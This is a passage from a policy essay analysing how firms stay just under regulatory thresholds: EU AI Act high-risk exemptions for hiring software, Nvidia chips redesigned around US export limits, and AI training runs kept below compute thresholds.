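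A court might not accept this last point, because the Act separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, while the Commission is using foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. The Commission's position is easier to defend when a provider says nothing about hiring than when it excludes hiring. The draft also leaves room for a provider to exclude hiring in every document while knowing that many of its customers use the product for hiring anyway. That knowledge may not count, since intended purpose depends on the information the provider supplies.

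Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The original provider must normally give the new one documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one. If the provider of a general chatbot has specified this, a small employer that sets up the chatbot to rank applicants could become responsible for documenting and testing a model it cannot inspect, with no right to the original provider's help. The risk to applicants is the same whichever company holds these duties.

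### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system that has a listed use if the provider intends it to do at least one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
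4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemptions apply only to Annex III systems, and never to a system that profiles people. They cover four kinds of task, on the grounds that such tasks do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. If a system fits one of the four descriptions, the law presumes that it poses no significant risk, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is safe. The descriptions therefore serve as proxies for the absence of significant risk.

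The European Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because it assesses which documents deserve a person's attention. Looking up the relevant law for a benefits official is a preparatory task, but recommending whether to grant the benefit is not.

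The word "improve" is also read strictly. A tool can polish a finished text or flag a contradiction in it, but if it checks a person's decision and proposes a substantially different one, it is reviewing the decision rather than improving it. The tool's changes should not affect anyone's rights or economic position.

The exemption for detecting patterns is more generous, because the tool's findings may lead a person to change a completed decision. The standard example is a tool that detects anomalies in a teacher's grading. The Commission wants the tool to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it, and the human review that follows to be "meaningful and comprehensive". Token review is a problem here too. If a head teacher changes every flagged grade without rereading the work, the tool is in practice doing the grading.

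Adding a human reviewer does much less to help a company avoid regulation under the AI Act than under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission says that human involvement cannot take a system out of Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose. It matters only as evidence that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A lender might therefore avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each credit score, but the scoring system would still be high-risk.

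Systems that profile people cannot use the exemptions, a restriction that probably matters most in hiring. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the Commission reads as requiring some prediction, assessment or judgement. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but judging whether an applicant suits a job is. The restriction also applies when the person profiled is not the applicant. In an example from the Commission, a tool that looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them loses the exemption. A tool that audits past hiring with anonymised data keeps it.

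### One hiring product in several designs

Suppose a company sells software that reads 300 CVs for a vacancy, scores each one and shows the recruiter a ranked list, which the recruiter can ignore. The Commission's draft classifies an almost identical example as high-risk. The company then considers redesigning the product as a sorter, a summariser or a set of linked modules. The table gives the likely classification of each version, based on the Commission's examples where one fits and on its reasoning otherwise.

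| Design | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Sorts CVs by the vacancy applied for | Exempt |
| Sorts CVs into "strong", "possible" and "weak" | High-risk |
| Copies each applicant's degrees, job titles and dates into a standard summary | Exempt |
| Writes a summary of each applicant's strengths and gaps | High-risk |
| Chooses which facts to include in a 100-word summary, without giving opinions | Unclear |
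| Three exempt tools, each used separately | Exempt |
| The same three tools, linked so that together they choose whom to interview | High-risk |

Replacing a score with three folders does not avoid the high-risk classification, because the folders are still a ranking. Describing strengths and gaps does not avoid it either, because "evaluation" includes qualitative judgements. The summary without opinions is the hardest case. A two-page CV has perhaps 800 words, so a 100-word summary leaves out most of it, and the choice of what to leave out could decide who gets an interview. An authority could argue that this affects the substance of the decision, while the company could argue that the summary only presents facts. The outcome might depend on whether the software selects the same kinds of fact for everyone or selects facts based on their relevance to the job.

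The modular design needs more explanation. The Commission gives these examples of exempt hiring tools:

- software that organises the information in CVs in a database that recruiters can search
- a tool that checks professional accreditations against official registers
- a scheduler that arranges interviews.

Suppose the company links the three systems. The scheduler then offers interview slots to everyone whose database entry matches the recruiter's saved search and whose accreditation the checker has confirmed. None of the three systems scores or ranks anyone, but together they produce a shortlist, and applicants who aren't on it hear nothing.

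The European Commission would assess the linked tools as one system. When several parts have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about a person, the exemptions for the individual parts no longer apply. The Commission says this is meant to stop providers from circumventing the rules by splitting up a system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A procedural or preparatory part can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the assessment.

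This seems the right approach, because linking the parts can create a risk that they lack separately. But the searchable database may be riskier by itself than its exemption suggests. Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants have foreign degrees, and the software misreads the degree on 10% of their CVs and on 2% of the other 240. If all the applicants have the required degree, a search for it misses about six of the 60 and about five of the 240. A recruiter who relies on the search will not notice these omissions. The search therefore excludes foreign-trained applicants at five times the rate of the others, even though the database does not evaluate applicants.

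The Commission also classifies as high-risk a tool that searches CV databases using a recruiter's criteria and generates a shortlist. That tool is not very different from an exempt database with a search box. A provider could try to stay exempt by making the recruiter click "search" and calling the list "results" rather than a shortlist. The draft does not make clear how much the software must contribute before a database becomes a selection tool.

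The case is harder when three different companies sell the modules and the employer links them, because perhaps none of the providers intended the combined use. The employer may then have changed the systems' purpose and become a provider itself, as with the chatbot. If a seller includes a ready-made connection or advertises the combination, that is good evidence that the combined use is part of its own intended purpose. An ordinary data-exchange interface, which most business software has, would be much weaker evidence.

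### The file and the register

Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market. The Commission expects the provider to describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. An authority can ask to see the documentation at any time. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the system in the EU database, where the Commission encourages customers to check the claim before they buy.

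In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending the registration of exempted systems. Parliament and the Council kept registration, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removed two items from the form, a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system is available. An entry still gives the system's intended purpose and the exemption claimed. A journalist could therefore find out that a CV tool performs a preparatory task, as its provider claims, but only an authority could demand the provider's reasons for that claim.

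This change probably saves providers little work, because they must still write down their reasons for their own files, and summarising them would take little more time. The summary could have helped rivals and researchers notice when a provider claims that a tool is too minor to influence hiring but markets it as a way to find the best candidates.

A more serious weakness is that these duties apply only if the provider accepts that its system has a listed use. The provider of a CV sorter can say that the sorter is for recruitment but only prepares the recruiter's work, and must then document and register the exemption. Or it can say that the product is a general document manager. If that is right, the system is not in Annex III, and the provider has nothing to document under Article 6(4) or to register. A provider with a doubtful case might well prefer the second claim because it leaves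 no record.

The database may therefore end up with the same null compliance problem as New York's published audits, because a missing entry could mean either that the provider broke the rules or that the product didn't have to be registered. Outsiders can at least start by looking at the product's advertising.

### What a wrong classification costs

Under Article 80, an authority that has good reason to doubt an exemption evaluates the system and, if it finds that the system is high-risk, orders the provider to comply and correct the problem by a deadline. A provider can be fined for ignoring the order or for misclassifying the system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the 2026 regulation extends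 this lower maximum to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger.

A provider that misclassifies its system by honest mistake mainly has to comply late. A dishonest provider with a plausible file may end up in the same position, because the authority has to show why the provider chose the wrong category. The file is supposed to make the provider accountable, but it can also help the provider argue that it acted in good faith.

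Take the estimate that compliance can cost as much as €400,000. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an authority ever examines and rejects the exemption, and that in half of those cases it proves intent and imposes the maximum fine, F. The expected cost of misclassifying the system is then

0.2 × (€400,000 + 0.5 × F).

For a company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine is €600,000, so the expected cost is €140,000, well below the cost of complying from the start. For a large company facing a €15 million fine, the expected cost is about €1.6 million. These estimates use invented probabilities and leave out lost customers and the disruption of correcting a product already in use, but they suggest that the fines could deter large providers much more than small ones, unless authorities check small ones often. If the authority can never prove intent, the expected cost falls to €80,000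 for both.

The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both the system and the model. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. It can also fine a provider for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, presumably including failure to register an exempted system. A CV tool that a start-up builds on another company's model would normally stay with the national authorities, which may have far fewer specialists.

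### The date as another threshold

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2027. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

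The new dates create another way to stay outside. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the regulation's preamble, one lawfully sold unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A provider could launch the CV-ranking product in November 2027, without claiming any exemption, and go on selling it for years. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

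The definition of a significant change matters a lot for software that changes every few weeks. A provider might divide a major redesign into twenty updates and call each one minor, much as it might divide a ranking system into modules. It would be sensible for authorities to compare the current version with the one on sale at the cut-off date instead of looking at each update separately.

The rule could also discourage some useful changes. Suppose a provider discovers in 2028 that its product ranks older applicants unfairly, and that fixing this requires a new design. The product is outside the high-risk rules as long as it isn't changed, but the redesign might make the provider subject to all of them. Discrimination law still applies, so the provider can't safely ignore the problem, but the AI Act would make fixing it more expensive.

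### Should providers classify their own systems?

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, every use listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. When Parliament and the Council added exemptions, more than 100 civil society organisations asked them in 2023 to restore the automatic rule, because the companies deciding whether the duties applied would also have to pay for them. Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, argued in 2024 that the final Act relies too much on self-regulation and self-certification and has weak oversight. The penalty for a mistaken exemption does not fully remove the companies' conflict of interest.

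The automatic rule would also have covered a lot of harmless software, including some of the Commission's exempt examples, such as a tool that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications. Applying the full set of duties to such a tool would protect nobody, and some providers would withdraw such tools or replace them with ordinary rule-based software.

The share of AI systems that are high-risk is uncertain. The Commission estimated in 2021 that it would be 5% to 15%. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not tell for the remaining 40%, so the true share among those systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Lawmakers had not yet settled the exemptions, and the 2026 guidelines should resolve some of the doubts. But if many cases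 remain unclear, providers who classify their own systems will have considerable influence over which systems the high-risk rules cover.

A shortage of assessors is a further argument for self-classification. Authorities that were not ready to supervise high-risk systems in 2026 could hardly have approved every exemption as well. Nor would outside approval fit well with the rest of the Act. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the provider of a CV-ranking system normally certifies its own compliance. It would be odd to require an independent assessor for an interview scheduler but not for the software that decides who gets an interview. (Whether outsiders should classify doubtful systems is a question for the rules on burden of proof.)

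Self-classification is easier to defend than critics suggest, if somebody checks the results. An authority could start by comparing a sample of registered exemptions with the providers' advertising, which requires no access to the software. It could also search for products on sale for recruitment and ask why some are not in the EU database. The search would be more likely than the comparison to find providers that describe a hiring tool as a document manager, because they still have to tell recruiters what it does to sell it.

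## Chips designed to stay under United States export limits

US export controls on AI chips rely on numbers that manufacturers print on datasheets, which leave much less room for argument than the question of whether a hiring tool merely prepares a decision. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has repeatedly redesigned its products to fall below the limits. It did so openly and sold the redesigned chips as versions for China.

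### The 2022 rule and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to China in October 2022. It expected to refuse most applications. Its stated aim was to limit China's ability to obtain such chips and to develop AI for military and surveillance uses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met both of these conditions:

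1. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting memory.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations and 300 trillion 16-bit operations both come to 4,800. The second condition matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

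Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 when 312 is multiplied by 16, and its links ran at 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the H800 by cutting the link speed of the faster H100 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing either speed, and it reduced link speed because that affected its customers less.

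How much less depends on how long the chips spend waiting for each other. If s is the share of training time that the original chip spends waiting on its links, then

new training time / old training time = 1 − s + s × (old link speed / new link speed).

If s is 10%, training takes 5% longer on A800s than on A100s, and 12.5% longer on H800s than on H100s. A buyer could roughly make up for the lost time with a few more chips. The 10% is an invented figure, and a badly organised cluster would wait longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, after its engineers did a lot of work to hide the delays caused by the slower links.

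### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau revised the rule in October 2023. It had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new version dropped the link-speed condition, as National Law Review also notes. (In one reply to commenters the Bureau wrote that it was keeping this condition, but the text it adopted does not contain it.) Two measures now decide whether a chip needs a licence. The first is the old processing figure with a tidier definition:

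total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length.

The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiplication followed by one addition as two operations. The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres.

The limit on performance density is meant to stop what the Bureau of Industry and Security called a workaround, buying many small data-centre chips that together equal a restricted one. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful design into four small chips, each below the total processing performance threshold of 4,800.

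For data-centre chips the two measures create three levels of control:

- A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, needs a licence, which the Bureau presumes it will refuse for China.
- A chip below that level falls into a middle band if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. The exporter must notify the Bureau before shipping to China and wait 25 days, during which the Bureau can object.
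- Any other chip needs neither a licence nor a notification under this entry.

The A800 and H800 both landed in the top level, because their processing speed had never changed. Nvidia needed a new design.

### Working out the H20

The H20, which became known within weeks of the revised rule, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second by Nvidia's specifications. The datasheet already counts a multiplication and an addition separately, so

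TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368,

which is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. The 8-bit figure of 296 trillion gives the same result. The H20 uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, so

performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9,

against a line of 3.2. The H20 therefore stayed out of the middle band as well as the top one, and Nvidia did not even have to notify the Bureau before selling it.

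The density rule made it more expensive to stay under the limits. The H20 is an H100 with most of its processing capacity unavailable, but the density calculation includes the area of unused circuits. A chip with only the silicon needed for a TPP of 2,368, at the H100's density of 19.4, would measure roughly 122 square millimetres and would need a licence. A chip with that TPP must measure more than 740 square millimetres to get below a density of 3.2. Nvidia therefore had to use about six times as much silicon as the processing required, which is a real obstacle to building cheap clusters from small chips.

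Nvidia prepared two other data-centre chips for China at about the same time, both also just under United States export limits. The L20 had a density of about 3.14 against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 against a limit of 1,600. With the H20, Nvidia had three chips within 4% of three different limits. This is bunching, but unlike with the French firms at 49 employees, there is no doubt that the change was real, because buyers can test the chips.

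The 2023 rule has a separate threshold for gaming cards. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia then introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. The exemption also depends partly on how the seller presents the product, much like intended purpose under the EU AI Act, but the TPP limit means sellers gain less from a convenient description.

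The table compares the main chips, using Nvidia's specifications for the fastest versions. The H200 is a later model that Nvidia sells worldwide.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
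| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has the same link speed as the H100, while the H800's links were slower. Nvidia had no reason to slow the H20's links because the Bureau had stopped using link speed as a criterion for its export limits.

### What the formulas missed

The last column shows the larger gap, in memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip can read data from its own memory. The 2022 rule explicitly excluded memory from its link-speed test, and neither of the 2023 measures includes it. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 20% higher than the H100's.

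Bandwidth matters most when a trained language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, the H20 can read all 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, which limits each chip to that many tokens per second for a single user. Arithmetic speed is hardly a constraint here, because each token takes about 140 billion operations and the H20 can do enough of them for 2,100 tokens a second.

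Serving many users at once changes the result, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for everybody. On these figures the H20 runs out of processing speed at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 catches up with it at about 44, and can go on to almost seven times the H20's maximum. (This ignores the memory that each user's conversation takes up. Long conversations favour the H20.)

The H20 is weak at training, which resembles serving many users because the chips process large batches of text together. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the raw processing power of one H100. But training has changed since 2023. Developers now improve reasoning models by having them write out many attempted solutions, and the H20 is good at that kind of work.

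It is hard to estimate how much the H20 added to China's computing capacity because the answer depends on the measure used. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship around a million of them in 2024. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP), but about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. Neither number is right for every use, and I would not trust an estimate of capacity that did not say what the chips were for.

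The Bureau had noticed the importance of memory by December 2024, when it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory chips. But the restriction did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not apply to the H20.

### Did Nvidia comply or defeat the rule?

Nvidia plainly complied. The government chose the numerical limits, consulted industry technical committees about them, and published them with worked examples. It also wanted them to be narrow so that ordinary trade could continue. A company that reads "4,800 or more" can reasonably conclude that the government has decided to allow anything lower. When a commenter argued in 2023 that companies' own compliance programmes made new controls unnecessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written." That reply was an argument for better rules, and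 it is hard to use it to fault Nvidia for following the existing ones.

In December 2023, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line so that China could still use it for AI, she would control it "the very next day." The H20 was such a chip, but her department left it uncontrolled for the rest of her term.

Only some of the chips defeated the rule's purpose. The A800 and H800 did, because the quantity the rule measured fell by a third or more while their ability to train large models fell by perhaps a tenth. They also fit the definition of avoision well, since they complied with the rule's wording, worked against its aim and made commercial sense.

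I think the H20 was threshold gaming with respect to running AI models, but mostly not with respect to training them. The Bureau introduced the 2023 measures under a heading about controlling chips for AI training, and the H20 was far less useful for training than an H100. If the aim was to limit training, the threshold largely worked. But the same document describes China's use of chips in both the "development and deployment" of AI models as a danger. Deployment includes a military running a planning model, and the H20 was at least as good as the H100 at running models for small numbers of users.

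### From a licence requirement to a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, but the published formulas did not change. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell. Designing a chip to stay under an export limit carries this financial risk because a chip made for a single market has few other buyers if the rules change.

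The US government reversed the policy in July. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, defended H20 sales by saying that the chip was only Nvidia's "fourth best" and would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they could now sell in China. Nvidia sold few H20s there afterward because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them.

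In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance and more memory bandwidth, so Lutnick's "fourth best" argument does not apply to it. Trump cited jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers as his reasons (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

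A payment to the government does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Such a payment may be good fiscal or industrial policy, but it weakens the claim that the thresholds mark the point where sales become too dangerous.

### The rule for sales to China since January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but the Bureau now considers applications for China case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It still presumes refusal for chips that reach either limit. The criteria now include memory bandwidth, whose omission from earlier thresholds had made the H20 so useful.

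The Bureau appears to have drawn these limits around existing products, whereas Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits in the 2022 rule. AMD's MI325X, which the 2026 rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

Several of the conditions make a repeat of the H20 difficult:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule.
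- Shipments to China can be no more than half of what the maker has shipped of the same product to US customers for use there.
- The applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

Under the second condition, the quota for a chip made only for China would be zero. The first condition prevents a company from avoiding this limit by launching a new design in both countries. Neither condition requires the Bureau to guess which specification a manufacturer will cut next. However, they do not help with chips below the 2023 limits, which presumably still need no licence unless the Bureau writes to the maker, as it did about the H20.

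The cap only weakly limits total capacity because it grows with US sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. Together, those chips would have as much processing performance as 3.3 million H20s.

The testing condition may also help the government raise revenue. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government at the same time raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so sending them to the United States for testing lets the government charge an import tariff before they go on to China. A direct fee on the exports would be harder to defend because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

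### Using the chips without importing them

A Chinese company can also avoid the limits by renting chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and using them over the internet, because nothing is exported to China. A commenter pointed this out after the 2022 rule, and the Bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. In the meantime, it extended the licence requirement to more countries and to foreign branches of Chinese firms.

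Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese firm had some chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China, but the Bureau by default still refused the same firm's application for a data centre abroad. The firm could avoid that default by renting computing power in someone else's data centre.

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is intended to prevent companies from using remote computing in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,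 because buyers there might pass chips on. It mainly concerns third countries, so the January policy still appears to govern direct sales to China.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new control applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If the Bureau of Industry and Security judges significance separately for each data centre, a Chinese developer could avoid the control by renting a modest amount of computing power from each of ten. Splitting the computing power this way would make one large training run harder, because all its chips need fast links to each other. It would hardly affect running a trained model, since each data centre could serve different users with its own copy.

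## Training AI models just under a compute threshold

US export rules mainly limit how fast each chip can work. Some laws on AI models instead set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An A100 chip running at full speed does about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, as Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At that rate, 5,300 A100s would take ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Slower chips could reach the same total by running for longer.

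### Why legislators count operations

Legislators want closer scrutiny of models that could, for example, help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much compute training will take, because it has to plan and pay for the chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, adds that the amount of compute is objective and that authorities can verify it after training.

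Compute is also a fair guide to how good a model will be. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used in training and the size of a model's errors in predicting unseen text. Particular abilities improve less smoothly. According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and the ability appeared fairly suddenly at around 2 × 10²² operations.

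Counting operations also spares small developers, since only expensive training runs reach the thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions about prices.

They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk. They would use it only as a first filter. A model past the threshold would get a proper evaluation, and the results would determine which precautions it needs.

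### The thresholds in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

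California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with large revenues. The first threshold of this kind, also 10²⁶, was in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked when he returned to office.

The European Commission can make exceptions to the EU threshold in both directions. According to its *General FAQ*, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate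 ESM3, a model of proteins trained with about 10²⁴ operations. A developer that stays just under 10²⁵ therefore escapes only the automatic classification, although the Commission would have to find out what the model can do before designating it.

### Landing just under 10²⁵

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute, C:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

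For each token of training text, every parameter (weight) in the model takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

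which is 10% below the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over it. The developer could get back under by leaving out about 2% of the text.

Cutting training compute from 1.02 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵ operations would hardly change a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law in which prediction error is proportional to C to the power of −0.15, where C is training compute. Under this law, the cut raises the error by about 0.3%, which is less than the paper's estimate of around 1% for the ordinary variation in such results. If a developer had planned to use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, cutting to 10²⁵ would raise the error by about 11%, which is a real loss of quality.

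A developer whose model is close to the threshold gives up almost nothing by staying under it, and doing so removes almost no risk. French employers who stop at 49 workers are in much the same position. This flaw is minor if only models that were already close to the threshold can slip under it, but it would be more serious if developers could also get models under it that would otherwise have been far above.

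### More capability for the same count

One way to stay under a compute threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in a text. A teacher can supply its estimated probability for every possible next token, so the student learns more from the same text. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinarily trained ones with 60% less compute.

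Some distillation results look more dramatic. A 2025 post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and policy writers from Google DeepMind reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT still fell short of its teacher, and closing the remaining gap may take a disproportionate amount of compute.

Developers already distil models routinely, usually because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta, for example, trained the smaller models in its Llama 4 family with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Training a large teacher solely to get a student under a threshold would make little financial sense, because the two together need more compute than the student alone. It makes more sense for a developer that already has a teacher or can use another company's.

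A developer can also expand an existing model by copying its parameters into part of a larger network and training the result. The larger model starts with what the smaller one learned, and published experiments report savings of 20% to 76%.

Fine-tuning, or further training on selected data, usually takes under 1% of the original compute and mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. Reasoning training is an exception. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the successful attempts. According to Epoch AI, this raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 is GPT-4o with additional training that took less than 10% of the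 original compute, but OpenAI has not published the figures.

Finally, a finished model can do more computation each time someone uses it, by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. In one coding test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, using a thousand times more computation per problem helped as much as using a hundred times more training compute. Outside mathematics and coding, the gains usually level off sooner.

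The Act's preamble counts compute from all activities intended to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). Epoch AI reports that synthetic data took up about 25% of the pre-training budget of the model phi-4. If the developer in the earlier example used 25% more compute to generate synthetic data, its total would rise from 9 × 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer there cannot stay under the threshold simply by splitting one large training run into two.

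But the total counts all operations equally, even though training for reasoning may improve a model far more per operation than training on ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos also find that the Act does not address using an earlier model as a teacher, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), it does not address computation during use.

The table shows how many operations an ordinary training run would need to match a model with 9 × 10²⁴ counted operations, if the compute savings that Pistillo and Villalobos collected applied at that scale.

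| Method | Training compute saved | Equivalent ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Distillation, controlled comparison | 60% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Distillation, upper estimate | About 90% | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computation in use | About 99% | 9 × 10²⁶ |

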